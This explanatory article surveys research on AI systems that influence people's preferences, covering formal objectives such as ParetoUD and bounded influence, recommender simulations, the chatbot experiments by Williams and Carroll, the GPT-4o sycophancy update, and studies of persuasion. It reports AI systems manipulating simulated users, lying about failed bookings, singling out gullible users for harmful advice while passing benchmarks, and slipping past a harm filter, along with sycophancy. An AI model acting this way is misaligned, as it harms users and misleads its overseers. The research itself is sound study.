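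The weights can also be chosen without a forecast. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) recommends that people making life-changing decisions take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward, but note that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if the person reassesses the weights at every decision.

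Constrained real-time reward forbids influence outright. The AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction).

An assistant could still compare grocery prices for Alice if this did not change her cognitive state. It could not teach her anything that changed how she evaluates food, or help her out of an addiction that she would otherwise have kept. Because the two distributions must match exactly, the constraint rules out any policy with even a small chance of changing her cognitive state from what it would have been under the baseline. For a social media feed, where every post may have some effect, the constraint could rule out almost every policy except the baseline.

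Privileged reward uses one chosen reward function throughout:

U_PR(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

The chosen θ* need not be a state the person will ever reach. One ambitious candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky had humanity's collective wishes in mind, but the idea also applies to one person. Derek's extrapolated self is an appealing choice of judge, but nobody can produce that version of Derek and collect his ratings, so someone would have to decide how to extrapolate from the Derek who exists.

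Carroll and colleagues add that optimizing privileged reward can push a person away from θ*, as in Derek's case. This objection is weaker than it was for initial reward, because if θ* is the right standard, influence that scores well under it is not a mistake. The difficulty is choosing θ*, and developers may do so by accident. For example, a reward model that blends many people's feedback acts as a privileged reward even though nobody chose it.

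### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow beneficial influence without first defining which influence is legitimate. It begins with the expected total that a policy earns by one fixed reward function:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

A policy has the property of unambiguous desirability (UD) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

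Inaction always has this property, because comparing it with itself gives a tie for every self. ParetoUD therefore also requires Pareto efficiency: no other UD policy may be at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. Both conditions compare totals only within a single self's scores, so different selves' scores don't need a common scale.

The paper's example is Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career or leave Taylor undecided. Undecided Taylor rates the careers equally, but after becoming a cook or a teacher, Taylor prefers the career taken up, so the case is normatively ambiguous. However, all three versions of Taylor rate staying undecided last.

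Encouraging either career is therefore better than inaction for every self. Neither option is better than the other for all of them, since switching from cook to teacher is worse by the cook's scores. ParetoUD rejects inaction and accepts both options, but does not choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues compare UD with two philosophical tests for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. On their account, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) objects that a manipulative nudge may pass this test because it changed how people judge it, and requires people to agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial.

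Converting Bob passes Paul and Sunstein's test because influenced Bob is delighted, but it fails Pettigrew's because natural Bob objects. Encouraging Taylor to cook passes both. UD extends Pettigrew's idea from single nudges to policies with many steps, and it also requires the agreement of selves who never come to exist. For the AI to encourage Taylor to cook, the Taylor who would have become a teacher must also agree.

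### How restrictive ParetoUD is

This extra requirement can rule out helpful advice because of a self that could exist only through manipulation. Carroll and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from their definitions. If the AI could also persuade Taylor that all careers are contemptible, the resulting Taylor would rate staying undecided above both jobs. This self is reachable, so it belongs to Θ, and neither career would satisfy UD, even if the AI never manipulated anyone.

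The problem gets worse as AI systems become more persuasive. Each new self the AI could create adds a condition that a policy must satisfy to count as UD, so the set of UD policies can shrink but never grow. Excluding selves that result from manipulation would remove their veto, but someone would then have to define manipulation, which UD was meant to avoid.

A simpler fix would be to consult only the selves that can arise under the proposed policy or under inaction. Taylor could then receive career advice again, while natural Bob could still veto his own conversion. This version would also choose inaction in all four cases in the table. It would no longer protect selves who arise under neither policy, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

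Other vetoes would remain. Under UD, a self that loses a hundredth of a point can block a plan that every other self rates a thousand points higher. An error in one learned reward function can also block it. But UD is easy to satisfy when inaction is terrible. If doing nothing means crashing a car, even a very bad driving policy may qualify. How cautious ParetoUD is therefore depends on both the baseline and how much the selves disagree.

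A designer could replace the veto with a compromise between selves. One option is to minimise the largest regret, where a self's regret is how far its total falls below the best it could have had. Over five steps, this means showing Bob three conspiracy videos, which leaves natural Bob with a regret of 330 and influenced Bob with 400. Another is to maximise the total of whichever self does worst, which means showing him two videos, for totals of −170 and −100. Both rules need a common scale, and both result in showing conspiracy theories to someone who did not want them. Carroll and colleagues expected minimax regret to have such problems, and they did not find clearly better results in an early look at standard rules for combining different people's welfare.

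"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that designers must either accept a strong bias towards inaction or decide which influence is acceptable. It suggests reconsidering whether to build a system that has no unambiguously good actions available.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people, and they try to set limits on how. They criticise ParetoUD as too conservative, but overstate the point by claiming that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always satisfies UD, but Taylor's case shows that inaction can fail the Pareto condition.

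Under their proposal, an AI maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being, subject to constraints on how the person changes along the way. Besides limiting later regret and conflict between layers of preference, they propose a constraint called bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under a policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

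where d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. With a positive budget, a tutor or therapist could change someone by a limited amount, which constrained real-time reward forbids. This is a useful middle ground. But comparing averages can miss large changes. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the user's expected position may stay the same, and Δ would be zero.

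Bounded influence also cannot distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the two cognitive states in each case are one unit apart, a limit that prevents Bob's conversion also prevents the trainer from energising Diana for the same length of time.

Another constraint, epistemic integrity, does better. It requires that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Promoting false conspiracy theories violates it, while nudging someone to exercise need not. This gives a reason to treat the two cases differently that their payoffs don't provide. But Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. It wouldn't settle Derek's case, because he already knows that poetry may not make him happy.

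The final constraint, empowerment, requires the AI to preserve people's future options when it is unsure what they want. This is a sensible protection against lock-in, but it could favour leaving Taylor undecided, the outcome all three of Taylor's original selves rate last.

Designers still have to make most of the normative choices. The "true" well-being that the AI is supposed to estimate is itself a privileged reward, and designers must also choose the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and warn that a baseline of no intervention may be wrong if someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They acknowledge that their constraints are not uniquely correct. Their framework breaks one large decision into smaller ones that people can inspect and argue about, but it supplies an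 independent standard only where the harm comes from false beliefs.

Another approach is to help users steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The platform maximises engagement time. For example, a user might want calm music while working but get absorbed in songs by a favourite singer.

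Suppose the singer holds her attention for ten songs on average and calm music holds it for five. Calm music becomes the better choice for the platform only if she refuses the singer more than half the time. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal of disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead she must plan.

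The model keeps the user's interests fixed during a session and counts only her deliberate side's reward. It therefore applies when someone already knows which of their wishes should take priority. Natural Bob could use the extra click to avoid conspiracy theories, but influenced Bob would have no reason to use it.

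## Evidence from simulated recommenders, trained chatbots and studies of users

Bob and Diana are hypothetical, as are the payoffs that make influencing them worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues use small examples like these to prove that an AI maximising a plausible objective can harm people, but their 2024 paper reports no experiments on people or trained models. Whether this happens in practice depends on three empirical questions: whether training produces behaviour that influences people when the reward favours it, whether deployed systems behave that way, and how much people's views or preferences change as a result.

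We cannot answer these questions from ratings alone. A chatbot can earn a better rating by changing what someone wants, by changing what they believe, or by telling them what they already like to hear. The first two change θ, but the third may not. It can still do harm, but that is a different problem from Bob's.

### A recommender that moves its simulated users

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users' preferences. Each simulated user had a preferred direction, represented as an angle, and valued items more the closer they lay to it. At each step, the recommender showed a list of items and the user picked one. The user's preferences then drifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy, though they still gave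 some weight to their existing preferences.

All users' preferences started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. They trained one recommender myopically, for immediate engagement, and another by RL for long-term engagement. For comparison, they defined natural preferences as those users would develop if a recommender showed them random items.

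They also trained versions with a penalty for shifting preferences. They implemented the penalty by adding two terms to engagement: the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences, and their value under users' natural preferences. With equal weights, the objective amounts to the sum of real-time, initial and natural shifts reward. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

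| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised RL got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region, where they chose items that were worthless by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less. The penalty kept RL's users much closer to both baselines. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Penalised RL therefore got less engagement than the ordinary myopic recommender, so a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt it.

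These results assume direct access to the users and their true preferences. A real company sees only what it showed people and what they chose, so the researchers also trained a model on 7,500 such histories and used it as a stand-in for the users. When RL was trained against this stand-in, its true score on the sum of the three measures was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The stand-in's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but put the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than double its true score, so an audit based on them would have badly underestimated its harm.

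The experiment shows that RL learns to influence simulated users when doing so increases reward. It cannot show how often influencing real people would increase reward, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting where RL would learn to exploit this incentive. The simulation separates preferences from beliefs by storing what users like and what they expect to see as different variables.

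### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams and Carroll studied the question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, and language models also rated the conversations. The chatbot was then trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and the updated version began the next round.

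The four settings involve quite different effects on the user:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | What earned the better rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it | Approval of an existing wish |
| Politics: a user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Approval of an existing view |
| Booking: a booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim that it succeeded | A false belief |
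| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks | A choice that makes the user happier later in the conversation |

Only the advice setting has the structure of Bob's case, where influence comes first and the reward for it comes later. It is also the one whose simulated users Williams and Carroll call unrealistic. The therapy and politics settings show that training can find behaviour people already approve of, even when it conflicts with the chatbot's safety training. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

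Not every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users to take drugs while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, so it needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups. This is a serious problem for testing, because the harm would barely change an average over all users.

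Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.) Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the fix had worked.

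Filtering the training data helped more. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it classified as harmful. The researchers tried four versions of the filter. These versions often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

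The conversations in Williams and Carroll's experiments lasted one or two turns. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become noticeably more harmful. Their results therefore provide little evidence about slow influence, which is the main worry about long horizons. The experiments also involved no real users, partly because training a chatbot to exploit people is ethically problematic. Williams and Carroll cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who used human annotators and found that RLHF can lead models to mislead the people rating them.

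### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, similar behaviour appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so they probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse. Because the changes arrived together, the incident cannot show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

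Users' approval helped both to train OpenAI's update and to clear it for release, but a trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch a model that is too good at winning it. Users in a small trial liked the update, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

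An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could help detect advice that people come to regret, but, as with recommenders, it would also give the system more time to benefit from changing its users.

The incident is good evidence that a deployed chatbot can become more sycophantic when its developer adds user ratings to the reward. It does not show that users' beliefs or preferences changed, because OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved and whether people liked it, but report no measurement of those beliefs or preferences before and after.

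### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still adapt their answers to what users seem to believe, but to very different degrees. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims. For each claim, they wrote prompts from users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, without adding new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each answer implied. The score is the slope β in

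logit(answer) = α + β · logit(user),

averaged over the claims and multiplied by 100, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Among the developers' flagship models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A score of 28 means that when a user goes from sounding undecided to sounding 90% sure of a claim, the probability implied by the model's answer rises on average from 50% to about 65%. When users set a task that took the claim for granted, instead of asking about it, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. A model whose answers barely shift with the user's confidence in conversation can therefore still build on the user's mistake when it carries out a task.

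Sycophancy does not seem to be growing quickly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations for a participant's position than against it, but that the upward trend since 2024 was small and not statistically significant.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from rewarding approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before this stage, the models had learned only by predicting text and imitating example responses, without any reward for pleasing people, yet they were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions.

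This makes it hard to treat sycophancy in general as a sign of the incentives in a DR-MDP. It does not rule out user ratings as a cause, because the preference training in these models did not use a live stream of thumbs-up data like OpenAI's. Williams and Carroll also compared the same chatbot before and after training on ratings, so existing sycophancy cannot explain the increase they found.

*FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT, one of the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy. Average scores can also hide the cases that matter most. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a user's fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own repeated answers were divided than where they were consistent. Models' answers are probably divided on many personal decisions too. All these tests measure how far a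 model follows its user, but not whether the user changes.

### How far people move

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured change in people directly by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

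Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments requiring people to sit through a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one.

That conclusion seems right for a chatbot with a fixed political message, but it is less reassuring about a system trained on ratings or engagement. The researchers chose the topic and told the chatbot what to argue, so the study tests how well persuasion works, not whether training creates an incentive for it. A trained system could focus on whichever subjects and users were easiest to influence, as the therapy chatbot did. The attitude measure is separate from approval of the chatbot, but it does not distinguish people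 who learned something about the policy's effects from people who came to want different things.

Other studies also suggest that models influence people much more when told to persuade them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side changed people's views, while models that answered naturally had no detectable effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, more sycophantic chatbots did not polarise people's choices. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

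*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on real people like Bob. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

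If those ratings had been a training reward, promoting conspiracy theories would have earned more reward than debunking them. Bob's payoffs assume this link between influence and reward, whereas Costello and colleagues measured belief and approval separately. But they compared promotion with debunking, while Bob's AI chooses between promotion and doing nothing. People may also have given higher ratings because they enjoyed hearing a case for something they already half believed, not because their beliefs changed. Later corrections reversed the change in belief. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try.
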